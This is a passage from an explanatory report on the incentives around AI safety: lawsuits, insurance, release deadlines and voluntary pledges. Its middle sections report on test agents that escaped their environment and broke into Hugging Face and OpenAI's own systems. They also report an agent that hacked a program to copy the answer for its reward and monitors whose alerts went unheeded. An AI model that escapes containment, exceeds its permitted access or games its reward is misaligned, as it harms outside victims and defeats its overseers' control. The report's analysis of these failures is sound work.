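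These warnings suggest that investors could lose money from unsafe AI, but not that they demand safety. Companies have to disclose risks, and disclosure also protects them, because investors find it harder to claim that a company misled them about a danger it described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that extra safety testing might hurt its competitive position. An investor who reads both kinds of warning could reasonably ask for more testing or less.

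A prospectus also covers only what shareholders might lose, which is no more than they invested, however much damage the company does. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second kind of prospectus for the public.

Share prices respond to AI failures, at least when the failure threatens sales. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Nobody was hurt, but investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Private investors can still refuse to invest more, but only over incidents they know about.

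### The lawsuits so far

Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the insurer Testudo that CSIS cites. Five of these lawsuits show the range of claims.

| Who is suing | Legal theory | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Authors, against Anthropic | The company infringed copyright by using pirated books | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion; a judge gave preliminary approval in 2025 |
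| The New York Times and a group of authors, against OpenAI | The company infringed copyright by training on their work | Pending in mid-2026 |
| The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide, against OpenAI | ChatGPT was a defective product and contributed to his death | Pending in mid-2026 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, against OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in violated California's computer crime law | Filed on 29 September 2026 |
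| The state of California, against OpenAI | Unfair business practices and a public nuisance | Filed on 16 November 2026 |

The first case on the list has cost a developer the most. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole settlement, and Semafor reported in October 2025 that the company would pay some of it from its own funds. The settlement equalled almost 5 per cent of the $32 billion Anthropic had raised from investors by then. Copyright suits are better suited to the courts than most claims over unsafe AI. The victims are easy to identify, the books are on a list, and the law sets damages for each copied work even if the author can't prove a financial loss.

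LASST's suit tests whether a developer is legally responsible for what its agents do. Its lawyers argue that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers, or caused others to access them, without permission. OpenAI might reply that the agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a section of California's Civil Code, in force since January and separate from SB 53, rules out that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Duball called the case a class action, but the other reports describe a suit by a nonprofit. Hugging Face is not the plaintiff, so the court may also have to decide whether LASST can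 sue over an attack on someone else.

California's case is broader. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, after publicly disclosing only 27 incidents. If this is true, customers and investors could have reacted to at most about a third of the incidents.

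The state wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order. The order could matter more than the money, because a company can't simply pay and continue as before.

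OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), and that this is a problem for "every major AI lab", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). Saying that the problem is widespread is weak public relations, but it could be a better legal argument than it sounds, at least in negligence cases.

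### Why liability weakens as the harm grows

Under the negligence rule that covers most accidents, a company pays for harm only if it was careless. Trout explains that courts are supposed to ask whether more caution would have been worth its cost, but in practice they mostly compare the company with the rest of its industry. If every lab tests its agents in leaky environments, a lab that does the same may look reasonably careful. Strict liability would remove that defense, because a developer would have to pay for the harm however careful it was.

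A victim also has to trace the harm to somebody. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write convincing emails and empty a small firm's bank account. The firm probably can't find out which chatbot they used, or prove that they would have failed without it. If victims recovered only one dollar in five, a filter that costs $30 million and prevents $100 million of fraud would save the developer only $20 million in damages, so the developer would lose money by installing it. In the earlier example of two labs, liability had to reach 160 to stop one lab from releasing early on its own. If courts traced only half the harm, liability would have to reach 320.

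Some harms have no traceable victim. Trout mentions the decline of American newsrooms, which has so many causes that nobody could say whom to sue. A slow loss of trust in photographs or news would be similar.

Serious court cases can also take years, and a startup that needs investors' money next spring gives little weight to a judgment in the 2030s. If its investors expect a return of 25 per cent a year, a $1 billion payment due in ten years counts as about $107 million today. Damages can also only compensate people after the harm is done. That is tolerable when a dataset is stolen, because the owner can at least secure it again, but courts could not repair the damage from an engineered pandemic and would not exist after human extinction.

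Finally, the harm may exceed everything the company owns, as in Ball's example of a $5 trillion attack. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because it can't pay a judgment in full. Insurance is the traditional remedy.

### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer asked to cover fires in a restaurant's kitchen might charge €2,000 a year, or €1,200 if the owner installs an automatic extinguisher. It might also send an inspector to check the flue for grease, exclude fires that start in an uncleaned flue, or refuse cover altogether. This gives the owner much stronger reasons to be careful long before a fire than the prospect of a lawsuit afterwards does.

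An insurer may have reason to reduce risks to people other than the policyholder. LawAI gives the example of fire-resistant houses, which also protect the houses next door. A homeowner ignores that benefit, but a company that insures most of the street gains from it. American fire insurers acted on this incentive in 1896, when they founded the National Fire Protection Association, whose model safety codes local governments still adopt.

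Insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else will pay. It makes the world safer only if the insurer's discounts, inspections and conditions reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect" and tries to work out when it occurs. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

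Trout examined whether AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because they had little to sell in a crisis but might have raised the money from investors. The result surprised Trout, who had expected to find that developers were too poor to pay for a catastrophe.

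Those figures are from 2025 and are already out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, so a $20 billion liability was a third of the company's value. By June 2026, Axios thought Anthropic might go public at more than $1 trillion, which would make the same liability less than 2 per cent. A high valuation isn't cash and could collapse after a disaster, but inability to pay looks even less like the main problem than it did in 2025.

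Trout also asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and guesses that they wouldn't. It is only a thought experiment, but it points to problems that have little to do with money in the bank:

- **The race for market share.** A startup's managers may worry more about falling behind than about an unlikely lawsuit.
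- **Research that helps rivals.** Much safety research is a public good, so each lab does too little of it.
- **A shared reputation.** After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry.
- **Overconfidence.** Founders of young companies tend to be optimists, and an optimist ignores even a well-designed penalty.

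Suppose an accident at one lab would cost the industry $10 billion in lost business, split equally among five labs. That lab would lose only $2 billion, so it wouldn't spend $3 billion to prevent the accident, even though doing so would save the five labs a net $7 billion. Ortutay reports that Anthropic lists a serious incident at any frontier developer among its own risks. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want safer competitors, but it can't make them safer by itself.

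Trout cites a survey as evidence that disasters get too little attention. In it, 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer chose "much more" priority when the question's examples also included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This evidence is suggestive, but researchers in most fields would like more research.

Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier. Each would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and couldn't buy it from a "captive", an insurer that belongs to the company it insures. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6 to 10 per cent of the limit per year, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The developers would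 then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government would force insurance companies to cover them jointly.

A mutual insurer would resemble the industry bodies in the previous section. It could pay for research that no single lab would fund, and refuse to cover a member that ignored its rules. Because a careless rival could cost them all money, developers would have a reason to watch each other. But like those bodies, a mutual needs a statute. Trout warns that a looser law, with low limits and captive insurers allowed, would achieve little.

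### Insurers are backing away

Insurers are mostly trying to avoid covering AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude it from future policies, and that state officials approved over 80 per cent of insurers' requests for such exclusions. Most businesses can still claim under older policies that don't mention AI, and insurers may not use every exclusion they have obtained. According to Trout, even the older policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and attacks that count as war.

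A few companies do sell AI cover, including the specialists Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer. The insurer CFC added it to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI before agreeing to cover them. Such checks are how insurance should work as regulation, but cover is limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover in total, a fifth of what Anthropic paid to settle with book authors.

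CSIS blames insurers' retreat mainly on missing information. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether its safeguards exist. Some of the most capable models are now available only to selected organisations. Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, points out that this can prevent the people insurers rely on to evaluate these models from getting access to them.

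Insurers face another difficulty when many customers use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with $10 million of cover and a 1 per cent chance each year of claiming the full amount. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and the total won't vary much. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing and a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion. An insurer whose premiums comfortably cover the first case could go bankrupt in the second.

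Trout argues that when data is lacking, crude pricing is better than none. An insurer can charge more for a bigger operation or a riskier use, and require specific safeguards, without knowing the exact odds. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well this way. They priced terrorism badly before the September 11 attacks in 2001 because hardly any of them had considered an attack on that scale. AI catastrophes might resemble either case, although insurers have been warned about them.

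Private insurers would not be able to cover the largest catastrophes at any price. Anthropic says that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the capacity to cover one, according to Nolan. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover everything from hurricanes to car crashes. The attack Ball imagined would cost more than four times that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for losses that private insurers can't cover. This would help victims, but unless developers paid for it in proportion to their risk, it would also give them another reason not to worry about causing a catastrophe.

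### Which harms have a price

Trout separates product accidents, which hurt the customer, from accidents that hurt outsiders, and finds little evidence of market failure in the first group. That group includes wrong answers, faulty code and leaked client records, and insurance exists for small losses of this kind. Copyright infringement hurts outsiders, but it is also costly to the infringer because the law gives copyright holders an unusually strong claim.

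Developers are less certain to pay for harm to individual users. A family can identify the chatbot and sue over a death, but a jury still has to decide how far the chatbot caused it. Fraud and other crimes that AI makes easier cost the developer almost nothing, since the victims seldom know which model the criminals used. Catastrophes would cost the developer the least relative to the damage. They would be impossible to miss, but the developer could pay for only a fraction of the harm, and only afterwards.

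The Hugging Face break-in is a borderline case. It hurt an outsider, but one skilled enough to detect the attack and well known enough for it to make the news. A smaller victim might never have found out who had broken in. The attack also left enough evidence for two lawsuits within four months. If a court makes OpenAI pay heavily or rebuild its testing, other labs will have a financial reason to contain their own agents.

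## Do release deadlines cut safety work short?

The economic models assume that a rival's release date leaves even a willing lab less time to work on containing its agents. Since 2024, people inside the labs, mostly at OpenAI, have said that this happens. Nearly all the evidence comes from current and former staff and from messages they have shown to reporters. These staff are in a position to know, but most won't give their names, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to journalists than contented ones.

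### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had tested a later model, GPT-4o, for catastrophic risks in a single week that May. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to finish in time for the launch, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. A member of the team that ran the tests, also unnamed, said a week had been enough to complete them but agreed that the schedule had been compressed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so even a short delay would have given Google the press attention.

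In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that testers who used to get months now got days. Some had less than a week to examine o3, a reasoning model, although METR had about three weeks. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

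In both cases OpenAI mainly defended the quality of the tests and said less about their length. It has a point, because people once had to read thousands of answers that a computer can now grade in an afternoon. Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what to look for, which seems to have been the problem with GPT-4.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

A 2026 case is the best documented because a newspaper saw some of the messages involved. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints a New York Times report of 29 September about two OpenAI employees who had emailed top executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, either to gauge their capabilities or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as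 quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The two employees, who had no permission to speak publicly, say the company added no security measures.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of other organisations and of OpenAI itself.

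The emails are stronger evidence than anything from 2024 or 2025. Executives had a specific written warning and gave the release date as their reason for continuing. But the public has only a newspaper's description of the exchange and doesn't know what else the executives wrote or whether they looked into the monitoring themselves.

凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a longer Chinese-language account of the same report, includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its development and recognised that it needed to improve its practices faster. This doesn't really answer the two employees, who did raise their concern internally and whose complaint is about what happened afterwards.

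They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, including about possible flaws in the software OpenAI uses to manage its daily security, and that the company had ignored each concern or acted too slowly.

Outside researchers had a similar experience. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI first objected to Hacktron's methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, belittled the effort in a shared chat channel. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. The report stayed in the official queue until one of the foundation's analysts contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

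These are ordinary computer security problems that many fast-growing companies have, and nothing in the two episodes suggests that a release date caused them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say staff were raising security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI had far less competition then, so some of the carelessness may be an old habit that deadlines have only made worse.

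Employees told the New York Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He may well have meant it, but a chief executive's intentions don't help much if the people running the tests still have to meet the old deadlines.

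### Did the deadline cause the break-in?

OpenAI's August technical report on the attack complicates this account. Sabin says a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. A month earlier, another internal team had seen agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Agents broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so the company had about three weeks after the alert, and more than seven after the first signs, to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

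So some of the monitoring worked, and the failure came afterwards, when somebody had to decide whether to stop a test. A deadline could easily distort that decision, because people who have heard that tests must move as fast as possible will want a very good reason to stop one. But Sabin gives no reason for the decision on 27 June, and the staff on call may have misread the alert.

The model mainly responsible was also a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so it may have had no launch date of its own. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, contributed less.

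OpenAI also found evidence that its training had encouraged the behaviour. When the tools that agents were supposed to use weren't working, some agents got round the problem by exploiting flaws in their environment, and training rewarded them for it. One agent that had been told to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and got its reward. With more time, someone might have caught the mistake in training, but a lab with no competitors could have made it too.

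Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads a research nonprofit, told the New York Times that OpenAI's safeguards seemed very poor and its training careless, but that other AI companies were not much better. Perhaps all four companies were rushing, or perhaps nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably. The evidence best supports the view that the release date helps explain why OpenAI left a known weakness unfixed, but not how the weakness arose.

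### Staff who left in the autumn

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. The Associated Press's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety. Neither company immediately replied to the news agency. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

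Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who can see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. The two labs in the earlier example justify rushing in the same way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

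Hubinger still works at Anthropic and had little to gain by agreeing, so Coxon is probably right about what many researchers there believe. That isn't evidence that Anthropic shortened any particular test, though.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If those launches were evenly spaced, there was one every three and a half months. At that rate, OpenAI could not have spent six months testing each model, as it did with GPT-4, unless it tested several at once.

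Robinson explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. He argued that OpenAI had done well by trial and error, but that the stakes of each failure grow as the technology becomes more capable (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He wanted labs to prepare a release as engineers run a nuclear plant, with several layers of backup and "careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

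OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, but it didn't say it would leave more time between launches.

Robinson is probably the best witness on this subject. He gave his name, he wrote the public documents on how OpenAI had tested its models, and he describes his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. Engineers at Boeing, who also complained of schedule pressure, often described their colleagues in much the same way.

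Fewer employees may speak out about safety in future. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's inquiry into it.

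Outsiders can't tell who is right. But the three also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. If so, fewer people will come forward the next time a manager cuts a test short, and a lack of complaints will be weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Models the companies held back

Companies have also given up sales and launch dates for safety. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company still restricts the latest version, Mythos 5.2, to organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research that apply for it. Everyone else can buy the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.2.

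OpenAI delayed a model called Astra in August while it reconsidered its safety practices. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Constantin reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests, and 凤凰网 reports that researchers had raised concerns. This is the clearest public case of a safety test stopping a launch. But the interruption was fairly short, because the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November.

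Anthropic and OpenAI may be holding back stronger models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Staff at the two companies doubt that their most capable models can ever be safe to release, since the models have been hard to contain or control even in internal tests. They are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to fewer customers, or stop training stronger models. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

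There are many sources, and they come from two competing companies. But every lab has unreleased models at any given time, and some aren't finished. The sources describe employees' fears and discussions, not decisions that either company has announced.

A company about to sell shares likes to have new products to show investors, so OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 removes a different sort of deadline. The decision does not in itself delay any model. Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more cautious of the two, published its prospectus in October.

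Withholding a model also has limited value if the company keeps using it. Customers can't misuse the model, but employees can still have thousands of copies writing code and running experiments, and any of those copies might escape, as OpenAI's research model did. The company may also lose little by withholding the model, since it still benefits from using it internally.

### Why they held back

Market incentives explain the restrictions on Mythos fairly well. Anthropic can charge security firms for the full model and everyone else for the safer one, and it avoids the embarrassment of criminals using its product to break into a hospital. It may also have acted from conscience, but the restrictions didn't cost it much revenue.

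OpenAI's cancellation is harder to explain that way, because it left the company without a new product while its rivals kept selling theirs. Fear of liability may have contributed. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states had asked it to preserve its documents. The lawsuits over the break-in came only after the cancellation, although the company's lawyers had presumably expected them.

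Staff pressure has the most direct support, since OpenAI cited its researchers' concerns. But two employees had raised concerns months before the break-in, to no effect. By September the attack had become world news, more than a thousand employees of the leading labs had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, and outside investigators had examined OpenAI's records. Employees seem to have more influence over a release when people outside the company are paying attention.

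Being more precise is difficult because so much happened in the same week. An independent report with new details of the attack came out on 25 September, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three days later. The New York Times article, the first lawsuit and the signing of the White House accord all came the next day. OpenAI's executives had commercial, legal and political reasons to be careful that week, in addition to the danger itself.

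Whether self-regulation works in time depends partly on whether companies act before or after harm occurs. Anthropic restricted Mythos before anyone had used it to cause a disaster. OpenAI slowed down only after its agents had attacked another company and it had passed up several chances to prevent the attack.

### What would count as proof

Interviews and leaked emails can show that release deadlines sometimes cut safety work short, but not how often. Three kinds of figures would help answer that, but no frontier developer regularly publishes any of them in full.

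| Figure | What it could show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent testing each model before release | Whether tests are getting shorter | OpenAI gave a figure of six months for GPT-4; outside evaluators such as METR sometimes state how long they had |
| Share of staff or computing power spent on safety | Whether safety work keeps up as a company grows | Occasional promises and estimates, but no regular accounts |
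| Releases that a company delayed or cancelled over safety | Whether a bad test result can change a date | Cases that companies choose to announce, usually without the original schedule |

Testing time is the easiest thing to measure, but a shorter test isn't always worse. A company that automates half its tests might do the same work in half the time. Comparing the same company's testing times across releases would be more informative. If its tests took eight weeks in quiet periods and two whenever a rival was about to launch, it would be hard to attribute the difference to efficiency.

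The share of resources a company spends on safety depends heavily on what counts as safety work. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 100 study dangerous capabilities and 600 train models to follow instructions. It could say that 2 per cent of its staff work on safety, or 14 per cent if it includes the second group, whose work also makes the product sell better. Companies would have to use the same definition before anyone could compare their figures.

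Delays are the most direct evidence that safety can override a schedule, but they are so rare that a company's record can mislead. Suppose a careful company's tests have a one-in-ten chance of finding a problem serious enough to delay any given release. The company would still have a 28 per cent chance of getting through 12 releases without a delay (0.9^12), and would then look like a company that ignores its tests. One well-publicised cancellation doesn't prove much either, unless we know how many other models were released on time despite worrying results.

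Some of the missing information would be easy to collect. California already requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, but not to say how long the tests took. Publishing the start and end dates of the main tests would reveal few trade secrets. An evaluator embedded in the company could also record each request from safety staff for more time, whether managers granted it, and the reason they gave.

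## Do AI companies keep voluntary safety promises?

Outsiders can compare the promises companies publish with what the companies did next, although companies seldom publish how long they test their models. Some researchers have scored many companies against the same list of pledges. Others have followed one company's pledge for years to see what happened as it became more expensive to keep.

### What became of the 2023 White House commitments

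Sixteen companies had signed the commitments to President Biden by July 2024. They agreed to test their models with help from outsiders, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

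In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the pledge about harms to society into four indicators, including whether a company takes steps to protect children. They searched each company's published documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for each indicator the documents showed it had met.

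The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple came last with 13 per cent (4 points). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which was measured by three indicators. They averaged 17 per cent there, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company got no point for an indicator if it disclosed nothing about it, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. This matters most for model weights, which are among a developer's most valuable property. Developers have good reason to protect them and to keep the details of that protection secret, so the 17 per cent probably understates what companies were doing. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

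Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have complied in private. They argue that a company that makes a public promise and says it supports transparency should expect people to judge it by what it discloses. That seems a fair standard for future promises, but under it a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise.

The scores could also be too high, because the researchers ignored leaks and press reports. For example, the Washington Post's report on OpenAI's one-week test of GPT-4o could not lower the company's score. A hurried internal test would also score the same as a careful one, because the indicator for internal testing is yes-or-no.

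The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company might have offered rewards for reporting flaws anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, saying what they did about each part and what they would have done without the promise. The companies that signed the September 2026 accord did not promise to publish such a report.

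### A report card from the industry's critics

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts used 37 indicators to grade each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

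The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. No company scored above a C- on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

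One could object that the institute chose judges who were likely to be harsh. It organised the best-known call for a pause in AI development in 2023. One of its judges, David Krueger, initiated a public statement comparing AI to other threats of extinction, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that lobbies for regulation. Experts who thought the danger was remote would surely have given higher marks.

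This objection applies to only part of the institute's criticism of Mistral, the French developer that came last. The institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. If they honestly think those risks are small, this amounts to marking them down for an opinion. But the institute also says Mistral needs to publish a full safety framework, which the company promised to do at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. That criticism is about a promise, so it doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause extinction.

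The grades also measure something different from what Wang and colleagues studied. A company could keep every promise and still get a D if the promises were weak. The finding about weakened pause pledges is more useful here than any of the grades because it doesn't depend much on the judges, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

### Three disputed releases

Several American developers also promised in Seoul to follow their safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether they do. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's findings, including three releases that the group thinks broke the companies' own rules. The companies disagree in each case.

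In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company said that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, examined the wording and concluded it was not ambiguous.

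OpenAI's account of what it meant may be true, since companies often draft rules badly. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under its interpretation, the safeguards depend on an ability it can't reliably test for, so it could keep releasing models indefinitely without having to apply them. No independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons for longer before answering. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When asked again,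 the company said it had also run further evaluations, and that these showed it could safely release the update.

Seven days after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this model, which is plausible but not certain. Google's first answer was weak even if it was true, because a large improvement counts under the framework whether or not the underlying model is new. If its second answer was true, Google kept its promise to evaluate, but it didn't publish those evaluations at the time, so outsiders couldn't verify the claim.

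The breach is easiest to see at xAI because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that honesty matters, if anything, more in a model that acts on a user's behalf. A coding agent could, for example, falsely report that it had fixed a security flaw.

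xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a rate of 49 per cent. If the benchmark had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way, so the model's true rate could easily have been above the limit. And a company that wants to release a model can keep adjusting it until it just passes. Numerical limits make violations easier to spot, but they also give a company something precise to aim for.

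### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the strongest promise of any frontier developer. The idea of a responsible scaling policy came partly from Holden Karnofsky, who developed it with METR in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that he wanted such policies to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company has said it can't safely train a model with a certain ability until certain protections exist, its staff have a strong reason to get those protections ready.

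Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy has changed many times since.

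| Date | Version | Main changes |
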